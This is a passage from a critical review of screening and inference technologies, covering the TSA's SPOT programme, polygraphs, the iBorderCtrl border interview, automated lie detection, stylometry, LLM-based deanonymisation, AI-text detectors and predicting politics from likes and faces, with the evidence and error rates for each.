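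SPOT moved from observed signs to a score to a sanction, as such systems usually do, but people did the scoring. Two officers watched the queue at a checkpoint and chatted briefly with passengers, spending less than 30 seconds on the average person. They had learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and related conditions, and the procedures assigned points to these signs. If a passenger's total reached a first threshold, officers patted the passenger down and searched their bags while making casual conversation and watching for more signs. This took 13 minutes on average. If the total then passed a second threshold, or if the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

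Officers' referral rates ranged from zero to 26 per 160 hours of work. At least 76 of the 2,199 officers in GAO's analysis had no part in any referral over two years. TSA suggested that differences in airports' passengers, airlines and local police may explain part of this variation. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently.

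The main evidence for SPOT was a study that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, published in April 2011. The study compared, at 43 airports, 23,265 passengers whom officers selected using SPOT with 71,589 whom they were supposed to select at random. It counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited items, or if the police arrested them. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured.

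The officers did not treat the two groups alike, which makes this result less impressive. They knew which passengers they had selected at random, and may have searched them less carefully. The points system also made arrest more likely for the SPOT group. Suppose that five points lead to a search and eight to a call to the police (TSA kept the real thresholds secret). A passenger selected by SPOT begins the search with at least five points and needs at most three more for the police to be called, while a randomly selected passenger begins with very few or none and needs about eight. Police therefore saw far more of the SPOT group and had more chances to arrest them.

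The reasons for the arrests fit this explanation. Everyone arrested in the randomly selected group had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, including outstanding warrants, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct. Police find warrants by running background checks, and drunk passengers are easy to notice without a theory of deception.

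Selection was also not properly random at some airports. At one, officers called out a number such as "seven" and chose the seventh passenger. Some airports excluded types of passenger whom local officials thought it unreasonable to search. If these passengers were less risky than average, excluding them would have made random selection look better and SPOT look worse by comparison. GAO concluded that the study could not establish whether SPOT worked.

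The DHS study also tested 41 individual signs and reported that 14 were significantly more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO extended the analysis to all referrals, it found that 18 signs were significantly more common among high-risk passengers on at least one outcome measure, but 20 were significantly more common among other passengers on at least one measure. Neither result deserves much weight, because the database accepted only eight behaviours per passenger and lacked basic checks for errors.

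GAO also counted what happened to the passengers whom officers referred at 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012.

| Stage | Passengers | Share of all referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Officers referred the passenger for a search and conversation | about 61,000 | 100% |
| Officers called the police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Police made an arrest | 365 | 0.6% |

At 13 minutes per referral, officers spent roughly 36 hours on referral screening for each arrest. The database had six categories for the reasons for arrest: fraudulent documents, illegal immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". TSA officials said that air marshals had passed 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to look for links to terrorism, but they rarely if ever heard what those agencies found. So nobody had a ground truth for hostile intent, which SPOT was supposed to detect.

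DHS rejected GAO's findings. It argued that published research on lie detection had little to do with airports, and that it had its own supporting research, which it could not publish for security reasons. GAO replied that it had reviewed the material DHS provided, including a classified literature review, and that the published studies covered high-stakes situations such as a police interview with an accused murderer.

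DHS also argued that SPOT only looked for fear and stress, and sent people who showed them for closer screening, rather than trying to identify liars or terrorists. This is a better defence, since a pat-down is a mild consequence and even a weak sign can be a reasonable way to decide whom to search. But the sign must still do better than picking people at random, which the 2011 study had failed to establish. The defence also conflicted with TSA's own strategic plan, which said that behaviour detection must be "dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". The science was even weaker for that aim. The National Academy of Sciences had reported in 2008 that there was no scientific support for linking behavioural and physiological markers to mental states as complex as terrorist intent.

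TSA later cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 provided valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them to support, and together they covered 8 of the 36 signs. TSA ended the standalone programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening. According to GAO, TSA officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several factors in the decision to reduce the number of these officers.

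### The polygraph

Polygraph testing partly accounts for innocent people's nervousness by comparing each person's reactions to different questions. The machine records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and skin conductance while an examiner asks the questions. In the most common format, the *comparison question test*, some questions are about the incident, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" Others are about general past behaviour, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" The theory is that a thief will react more strongly to the question about the safe, whereas an innocent person will react more strongly to the general one. General nervousness should raise both reactions and so cancel out.

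A rival format, the *concealed information test*, does not assume that lying causes stress. The examiner mentions several possible details of the crime, only one of which is true. A reaction to the true one suggests that the person recognises it. The test works only when the culprit knows something that an innocent suspect would not.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, reviewed the evidence on both formats. It found 52 usable sets of laboratory results from 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median accuracy index (the same measure as AUC) was 0.86, which is well above chance and much better than unaided people manage. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

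When examiners set the threshold so that they wrongly judged about 10% of truthful people deceptive, they caught between 43% and 100% of liars, depending on the study.

Only seven studies of real police cases met the council's minimum standards. Their median was 0.89, but the council thought both this figure and the laboratory one probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy in practice. Field researchers can use only cases where somebody later established the truth, often through a confession, and these may not be typical. Examiners also usually know something about the case beforehand, and their expectations can influence how they run the test. The council compared the polygraph to medical tests, which seldom perform as well in general use as they did in early trials.

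The comparison is also vulnerable to the problem of innocent fear. An innocent suspect knows that the question about the safe is the one that could send him to prison. If he fears a false accusation, he may react to it as strongly as a thief would. High stakes might also make liars easier to detect, and the council found too little evidence to say which effect is larger. Examinees can also deliberately distort the results, which makes the polygraph less trustworthy for the people with the most to hide.

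All of these figures come from tests about specific incidents. Employers who screen staff for spying have no incident to ask about, so they ask general questions, such as whether someone has had unauthorised foreign contacts. These resemble the comparison questions, which makes reactions to the two harder to tell apart. An employee may also not know whether "no" is a truthful answer, since the question could cover a forgotten conversation at a conference. Spies are also far rarer among employees than culprits are among suspects, and a later section covers how many false accusations result.

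### An automated border interview

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to automate the questioning of travellers. A virtual policeman on a screen interviewed them, and software looked for what the project called "biomarkers of deceit" in their faces. The software used 38 features, including blinks of the left eye and increases in facial redness. The developers published their test of the lie detector in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018).

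Thirty-two participants took part in a role play. Some answered 13 questions truthfully. The others received a false identity and packed a suitcase containing soap powder in a clear packet, which stood in for drugs. The software divided the videos into 86,586 short records, each labelled truthful or deceptive. The developers trained a neural network on 30 participants and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. They repeated this with nine different pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications for each person.

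| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful person | 100 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 72 | 100 | 38 | 80 | 76 |
| Deceptive person | 57 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 74 |

The system's accuracy varied widely between participants, which the means don't show. It was right about one deceptive participant 10% of the time and about five others 100% of the time. It was right more than half the time for 13 of the 18 test participants. Someone tossing a coin for each participant would get at least 13 right about once in 20 attempts, so this is weak evidence that the system can detect lies in strangers at all.

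When the developers tested the network on new records from people already in the training data, accuracy rose to about 95%. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik suspect that the network had largely learned the peculiarities of individual faces. The 86,586 records came from just 30 people, too few to learn a general pattern across 38 features, and records from the same person closely resemble each other. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also note that the system used 30 frames per second, whereas researchers who study very brief facial expressions typically film at 200.

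Even if the average figures held up at a real border, most of the people the system flagged could be honest. If it screened 1,000 travellers of whom 50 were lying, it would flag about 37 liars and 232 honest travellers, so only 14% of those flagged would be lying. Under the project's plan, a human guard would question these people further, which is much milder than refusing them entry, but the guard would know that the system had flagged them as lying. The Intercept (2019) reported that travellers in the voluntary pilot did not usually learn their results. Its reporter got hers only by making a request under European privacy law.

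The developers thought a larger and more diverse training set might help. The pilot in Hungary, Latvia and Greece ended in 2019. According to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), no lie detectors or emotion detectors were in use at EU borders at that time.

### Lies in written statements

Researchers have had more success studying what people say than looking for signs of nervousness. Truthful and invented accounts may differ, for example, in how much detail they contain or how much of that detail can be verified. Trained people who code statements for such differences reach about 70% accuracy. Interviews that make lying mentally harder reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. These figures come from *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether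 software does better.

A meta-analysis of 289 reports pooled the results of 3,653 models that classify written or transcribed statements. Average accuracy was 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. This is clearly better than unaided human judgement, and a program can process far more statements than a trained coder can. But the models still misclassify about one statement in four, which is little better than the older methods, and accuracy has barely improved in 25 years even though programs have become more powerful. Language models trained specifically on examples of lies were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly asked for a verdict without such training, were 1.2 points less accurate than the simple models.

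That last comparison is already dated. Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025, and only 12 of the reports in the relevant analysis used large language models, so newer models may do better. But a stronger model does not fix poor test data. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth was fully verifiable. A quarter used a well-known collection of genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers. A program can score well on this collection by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying.

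Most of the research also studies complete fabrications, whereas real liars often change only part of a true story. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked people to write a true account and then rewrite it with some lies included. The typical deceptive version was two-thirds true, and its lies came largely from the writer's own past experiences. After training on some of the 2,088 statements, the language model Llama-3-8B told truthful accounts from deceptive ones with 64% accuracy. Loconte and Kleinberg attribute the difficulty to how closely the deceptive accounts resemble truthful ones, which would limit any program that analyses only the text.

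Performance drops further on new kinds of lie. In the review, models tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on lost 4.7 percentage points on average, and some fell to chance. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, a model that did very well on familiar kinds of lie failed to generalise to an unfamiliar kind. *Domain-independent deception* found evidence that some linguistic signs of lying are common to different settings, but when a model was trained on one setting and tested on another, some results were worse than chance. The most relevant case for security agencies is one that Loconte and colleagues cite, in which a model that could detect lies about opinions failed to detect lies about intentions.

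A single accuracy figure can also obscure how readily a program accuses people. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* describes a language model trained on 1,536 statements. The model was right 67% of the time and caught 81% of the lies, compared with the 47% that unaided people catch. But only 63% of its accusations were correct. These figures imply that half the statements were lies and that the model called 47% of the truthful ones lies, compared with the 39% that people disbelieve. It caught more lies partly because it labelled more statements as lies, whether they were true or false.

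### Products shown to police in Beijing

At a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, Chinese companies presented cameras that return to reading bodily signs. The Star's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, describes three of these companies. All its information about how well the products work comes from the companies.

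Tiandy, a surveillance equipment maker, showed a camera that it said could measure the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people in about ten seconds, with more than 90% accuracy. It recommended the camera for areas where suspects wait for interrogation. Anyone with a blood pressure cuff could check this claim, and the camera might be useful for detecting medical emergencies in custody, as Tiandy suggested. But even if the camera is accurate, a raised pulse in someone waiting for interrogation is weak evidence of guilt.

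Anhui Wuyu Security Technology says that its cameras detect changes in blood beneath the skin of the face, and that its algorithms use these to determine a person's physiological and psychological condition. Its systems also analyse voices, and it says it can assess qualities including character and integrity. The company says that police, border inspectors and anti-corruption investigators in more than 20 Chinese provinces and cities use its products, and that employers from the military to kindergartens use them to screen job applicants.

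Lianxin Technology makes the broadest claims of the three. Its brochure says the system can assess a person's personality, emotional stability, "core motivations" and risk of committing a crime after they look at a camera for 8 to 12 seconds. The company says that more than 30 police stations use the system, that its language model draws on 80 million human samples, and that it has registered the model with China's internet regulator. None of these claims shows how accurate the system is, and the number of samples means little without information about where their labels came from. Researchers could at least check the crime-risk score against people's later behaviour, but the brochure already recommends using it to help decide whom to detain.

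## Identifying authors by their writing

*Stylometry* is the statistical analysis of writing style to identify or describe an author. Police can use it to try to identify who wrote an anonymous threat. Researchers can test it on texts whose authors they already know, which gives them much firmer ground truth than they have for emotions, lies or hostile intent. Its accuracy still depends heavily on how many people could have written the text, how long it is and what it is about.

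### Features of style

The most useful features for identifying an author are often *function words* such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry little meaning and are needed whatever the subject. According to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), a study of two New Testament books, authors use these words unconsciously, which makes them hard to disguise.

*Character sequences* are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation. The three-character sequences in "don't go" include "don", "n't" and "t g". Counting them captures habits of spelling, word endings and punctuation without anyone having to decide in advance which habits matter. *Syntax* is how a writer builds sentences, including their length and the order of nouns, verbs and clauses.

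There is little evidence that writing style is like a fingerprint, as people sometimes claim. In a survey of the field, *Authorship identification under domain shift*, Wang (2023) quotes the linguist Coulthard, who believes that everyone has their own version of their language. But Coulthard admitted in 2004 that nobody had begun to work out how much data it would take to identify one. A person's style also changes over the years.

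### A worked example

John Burrows introduced the best-known stylometric measure, *Burrows's Delta*, in 2002. It compares texts by their most frequent words, originally the top 150, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012). Suppose either Ann or Ben wrote an anonymous letter, and an analyst compares the texts using only three words. The table shows how often each word appears per 1,000 words. The averages and standard deviations (a measure of how much writers typically vary) come from a larger collection of texts.

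| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Letter | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 32 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |

The analyst converts each frequency into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. For "the" in the letter, this is (70 − 60) / 10 = +1. Delta is the average gap between the letter's z-scores and a candidate's, counting every gap as positive.

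| Word | Letter | Ann | Ben | Gap to Ann | Gap to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| of | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| but | −1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| **Delta** | | | | **0.67** | **1.37** |

Ann has the lower Delta, so the method attributes the letter to her, even though Ben's use of "of" is closer to the letter's. The z-scores stop common words from outweighing rare ones. The letter differs from Ann's writing by five uses of "the" and half a use of "but", and these gaps count equally because each is half a standard deviation.

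In *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) divide the distance between two texts into the contributions of individual words, so readers can check which words most affected the result.

Delta always picks one of the candidates, even if none of them wrote the text. If Ben's sister wrote the letter, Delta would still pick Ann. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses Delta to find the most likely author among those in its collection. This is sensible for a famous novel with few plausible authors, but police investigating an anonymous letter may not have a list of plausible authors.

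### From a short list to an open search

Choosing among known candidates is called *attribution*, and it is usually the easiest task because the analyst only has to find the closest match. *Verification* means deciding whether one particular person wrote a text. With no rival candidates, the analyst must decide how similar the writing must be to count as a match, often by checking whether the text and a sample of the person's known writing resemble each other more than they resemble the work of unrelated writers. An open search is harder still because it involves a huge number of comparisons and the true author may not be in the pool.

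Wang reports that programs have identified writers with over 90% accuracy when given 50 candidates and a few thousand words of known writing by each. Among 100,000 bloggers, a program's first choice was wrong about four times in five, though it was still right about 20,000 times as often as a random guess would be.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested verification and search on the same texts in ten languages. The best model at verification had an AUC of 0.968. At one threshold, it wrongly rejected 7.6% of same-author pairs and wrongly accepted 7.6% of different-author pairs. But when the same model searched 21,808 documents for another text by a given author, its top five results included one only 24.7% of the time. The best model at search reached 25.8%. The size of the pool explains the difference, since wrongly accepting 7.6% of 21,808 documents would produce more than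 1,600 false matches per search. Huang and colleagues did not train the models for the task, and doing so might improve these results.

### Topic, genre and length

Two texts about football share many words even when different people wrote them, so a program can appear to recognise an author when it has only recognised the subject. Wang cites an experiment in which the accuracy of a program that counted three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when researchers swapped the domains of the training and test texts. In another study, twelve verification methods all performed near chance when the topics of the texts did not match.

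This weakness has shown up repeatedly in PAN, a long-running series of evaluations in which research teams work on the same authorship problems. In 2015, the best English entry reached an AUC of 0.81, according to *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017). *Authorship Verification* (2016) describes another entry that scored only 0.60 in English and links the poor result to differences in topic and genre between the texts. The 2023 evaluation mixed written and spoken language, and Wang reports that one system scored 0.53, barely better than chance.

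Keeping topic out of a test is also difficult. For 2020 and 2021, PAN's organisers used fan fiction and treated each fictional universe as a separate topic. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) points out that such tests assume the labelled topics do not overlap, but stories from two universes may both be about space battles. Wang reports that a model using only content words scored 0.95 on a test that was supposed to control for topic. If the topics had really been separate, that model should have been nearly useless.

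Analysing function words reduces the influence of topic but does not remove it. In a collection of Greek newspaper articles by two authors, topic significantly affected the use of four of ten common function words. The linguist Grieve argues that stylometry works because people write in slightly different *registers*, varieties of language suited to particular situations. If Grieve is right, a suspect's emails to his bank may reveal little about how he would write a manifesto.

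A simpler problem is that word rates are unreliable in short texts. In a 50-word message, one extra "the" raises that word's rate by 20 per 1,000 words, or two standard deviations in the example above. A single "but" would put the writer 15 standard deviations above average. Many threats are one sentence long, but Wang notes that one verification method originally needed texts as long as a book, and that a later version still needs about four printed pages.

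### Deanonymisation with language models

People can also be identified by what they write about. Someone who mentions her city, her employer and an unusual hobby may be easier to find through those details than through how often she uses words like "the". In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use such details for *deanonymisation*, linking a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account.

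The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67% recall), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for 86, so 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The team points out that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, so the main change is that searching for thousands of people has become cheap.

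For larger tests, they divided the work into four stages. A language model first *extracts* identifying details from each person's posts. A *search* then compares these details and lists similar profiles. In the *reasoning* stage, a model picks the most likely match from the list or rejects them all. The last stage, *calibration*, ranks the matches by confidence, so that the attacker can choose how certain to be before naming anyone.

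The team used this method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the method correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles. Search without the reasoning stage matched 4.4%, and a classical method matched 0.1%.

The last comparison is somewhat unfair to the classical method, which was built to match tables of film ratings and cannot read free text. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with a classical method on Netflix ratings, the kind of data that method was made for. In the test that provided the least information about each person, the agents identified 79.2% of people and the classical method 56.0%.

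Lermen and colleagues say that content is their main signal, whereas researchers in stylometry treat shared topics as a source of error. In one test, they separated the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film forum and those from several specialised ones, kept only the film reviews, and tried to match each user's two sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that models could also infer who wrote anonymised scientific papers from very little text, which human reviewers could not do reliably.

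Real pseudonymous users would be harder to find than most of the people in these tests. Someone who puts a link to their CV on a forum profile is not trying to hide, and deleting the link afterwards leaves many other clues. The Reddit tests matched two halves of one account, which are probably more alike than a person's official account and a secret one. The team also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, already partly redacted for privacy. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct, though they could not be sure.

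Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common among ordinary users. Even if that is true, precision would fall because there would be fewer correct answers. Precision is 90% with 226 right answers and 25 wrong ones, but it would be 50% if the right answers fell to 25 and the wrong ones stayed the same.

### When the true author may be missing

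In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account somewhere in the pool. An investigator searching a forum for the author of a leaked document has no such guarantee. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this situation:

precision = π × T / (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have a match in the pool. T is the share of those people the method identifies correctly, and W is the share of them for whom it gives a wrong answer. F is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody.

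Suppose that a method finds the correct match for 60% of the people who have one, names a wrong match for another 5% of them, and names a match for 5% of the people who have none. If everyone has a match, precision (the share of named matches that are correct) is 92%. If one person in ten has a match, precision falls to 55%, and if one in a hundred does, it falls to 11%.

An attacker can raise precision again by naming somebody only when the evidence is overwhelming. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. This estimate deserves caution because, by their formula, the method must wrongly name somebody for no more than about one in a million people without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such people. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, a test of that size would probably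 find no errors, but fewer than one in ten of the attacker's answers would be right.

### An agent that relies on style

News articles usually contain little about the reporter's own life, so they are a better test of style. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that measures features such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, then has a language model compare the results. They scored it with *F1*, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

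The agent scored 0.827 when it had to pick out articles by one target author and had 500 of that author's earlier articles for comparison. The same model without the measurements scored 0.681. The agent's score fell to 0.363 with ten target authors. In an open search, it ranked the right author first for 7.8% of articles when it had a prepared database of authors and their work, and for none when it had to find candidates on the web.

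These results are much weaker than those for Hacker News users, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Zhang and Zhang used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models may do better. Style is also limited as evidence because writers can change it. When Zhang and Zhang had articles rewritten to hide the features that identified the author, the score for one target fell from 0.827 to 0.561.

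### Detectors of AI-written text

Universities already punish students based on a similar inference, using software to judge from an essay's style whether a machine wrote it. Some of these detectors measure *perplexity*, which is how hard the text is for a language model to predict. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI-generated text.

Early AI detectors made serious mistakes. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tried seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, Do reports in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, but they were nearly perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The likely reason is that people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that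 the detectors were less likely to flag the exam essays after ChatGPT was asked to make their vocabulary sound more native. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its product showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

The best commercial detectors now wrongly label human writing as AI-generated far less often, though others remain unreliable. The table gives test results on human-written text from the research group Epoch AI, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) and *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026).

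| Test | Human-written text | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established writers | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% |
| Epoch AI | The same passages | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | Applications from before ChatGPT was in use | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants |
| Isley and colleagues | The same applications | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 pages |
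| Park and colleagues | Non-native academic manuscripts, 2018–2022 | 13 public detectors | 0% to 100%, depending on the detector |

Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, so the 2023 result does not apply to every current product. How an institution interprets the output also matters. Pangram can label a document "mixed" as well as "AI". When the researchers counted "mixed" as evidence of AI use, the share of 2022 applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay rose from 0.5% to 11.9%, so a university that did the same could have falsely accused those applicants.

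Park and colleagues tested whether polish affects detectors by comparing manuscripts before and after professional editing by humans, which left the authorship and subject unchanged. Editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and they did not test the leading commercial products. Even those products lose accuracy on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*.

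Detectors also miss some AI-generated text. Epoch AI found that the three products caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10 to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author. For scientific writing, they missed 24 to 29%. As with stylometry, someone who tries to disguise a text is more likely to avoid detection.

A plagiarism checker can show a tutor the source that a student copied, but an AI detector gives only a label or score. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that universities should not use detectors at all, because nobody can verify the result and the process is unfair to the student. A detector with a very low false positive rate can still give a tutor good reason to look at drafts or ask the student about the essay. But a student who has no drafts cannot rebut a score by pointing to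 a mistake in the reasoning, because the detector gives none.

Several students have challenged such findings. In October 2026, Wallace's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (2026) reported that a University of Houston-Downtown student had successfully appealed against an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work. According to DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), an AI-generated news brief, Adelphi University in New York lost a court case in January 2026 after finding that Orion Newby's essay was entirely AI-generated. The brief says the court found that Adelphi had relied too heavily on Turnitin and had not given Newby a proper chance to appeal. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reported that a University of Michigan student has also sued over discipline for alleged AI use. These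 cases show that universities penalise students over alleged AI use, but not how often they penalise innocent students.

Even a correct flag may not establish cheating. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes text that a person wrote and an AI then rewrote. A student who asked a chatbot to improve her English could receive the same label as one who had it write the whole essay, though their intentions may have differed.

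### What an author's name leaves open

Police in the Tennessee case knew who had written the message, but that did not settle whether she meant it. Similarly, deanonymising a violent post could at best tell police who wrote it. They would still need separate evidence of the writer's intent and allegiance.

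## Inferring political allegiance from posts, online traces and faces

Researchers have tried to infer people's politics from the pages they like online, photographs of their faces and what they write. Most of this research predicts whether someone is liberal or conservative, or which party they vote for. Agencies that screen travellers and immigrants usually want to detect other things, such as support for a banned organisation or a willingness to commit violence.

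### Likes and followed accounts

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used data from 58,466 American Facebook users who had volunteered their profiles through an app. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 things users had liked, such as bands, politicians and joke pages. A cell contained 1 if the user had liked that thing and 0 otherwise.

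The average user had liked only 170 things, so almost every cell was 0. The researchers used *singular-value decomposition* to compress the table to 100 columns, each representing a pattern of likes that tend to occur together. They then fitted a *logistic regression*, which gives each pattern a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability.

With only two patterns, the formula for a user's liberal score might be 0.4 + 1.2 × (first pattern) − 0.8 × (second pattern). A user with 1 on the first pattern and 0.5 on the second would score 1.2, and the probability that they are liberal would be 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or 77%. The real model used 100 patterns, and the researchers always tested it on users whose data they had not used to set the weights.

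For the 9,752 users whose political views were known, the AUC was 0.85. The paper describes this as telling Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases", which is easy to misread because the figure is the share of pairs, each with one Democrat and one Republican, that the model ranks correctly. If the model labels people one at a time, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 77 correct labels per 100 people, assuming that the two sides are equally large and that their scores follow bell curves of the same width.

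That is still far better than guessing, and the likes don't have to be political. For example, people who liked Hello Kitty were more likely to be Democrats. Someone who avoids political pages may still reveal their politics. Such a model could be useful to a campaign deciding who to send leaflets to, because a mistake wastes only a leaflet.

*Parsimonious data*, a Danish study, used a narrower set of likes, only those on posts by parties and politicians, to predict which of nine parties people would vote for. Its subtitle says that a single like predicts voting behaviour, which is plausible because liking a politician's post is close to openly declaring support. But many people never like such posts. Of the 1,216 survey respondents who shared their Facebook identity, only 659 had liked a political post and intended to vote for one of the nine parties, so the analysis left out the other 46%.

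The same technique works on followed accounts, with a 1 for each account a person follows. But following is more ambiguous than liking. A journalist who covers an armed group may follow many of the same accounts as its admirers, and a model given only this list cannot tell them apart.

The labels are another limitation. They came from Facebook profiles, and political views were known for only one in six of the American users, so Engelmann and Nissenbaum's objection to learning from people who announce their politics applies. The labels are also imprecise. The 2013 paper calls the two groups "Liberal" and "Conservative" in one place and Democrats and Republicans in another, although some Democrats are conservative.

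### Faces

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied a similar method to photographs of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had stated their own politics. The photographs came from Facebook and a dating website. Facial recognition software converted each face into 2,048 numbers, which it normally uses to check whether two photographs show the same person. Kosinski fed these numbers into a logistic regression.

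The AUC was 0.72 in the largest sample, compared with 0.55 for human judges in earlier research. Comparing only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity lowered the AUC to 0.69, so demographics explain a small part of the result.

The test was easier than real life because it left out the political middle. On the dating website, 17% of users called themselves centrists and 26% did not know their political orientation. Kosinski excluded both groups, along with Greens, libertarians and people who answered "other", which removed about half of the users. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to about 66 correct labels per 100 people, under the same assumptions as before. If the software had to call every user either liberal or conservative, it would label about 33 in every 100 correctly and 17 incorrectly, and would give the remaining 50 a label they had not chosen.

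Critics also doubted that the information came from faces. The psychologist Alexander Todorov objected that photographs people choose for a dating profile contain many clues besides the face, according to VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*. Liberals and conservatives may make different choices about grooming, expression and how to hold the camera.

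Kosinski had measured some of these clues. Head position alone gave an AUC of 0.58, partly because liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and facial expression gave 0.57. Together with glasses and facial hair, they reached only 0.59, compared with the software's 0.73 on the same Facebook photographs. But he accepted that better measurements of such features might explain the whole result. In an interview with Simmons (2021) for Stanford's business school, he responded to comparisons with *physiognomy*, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features. He said that "we're not really talking about faces here" but about images, which also reflect style, affluence and image quality.

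This is a reasonable reply if the question is whether profile pictures threaten people's privacy, since a clue can reveal someone's politics whether it comes from their jaw or their haircut. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the software, because a model that relies on how people pose for a dating profile may fail on passport photographs, where everyone has to pose the same way.

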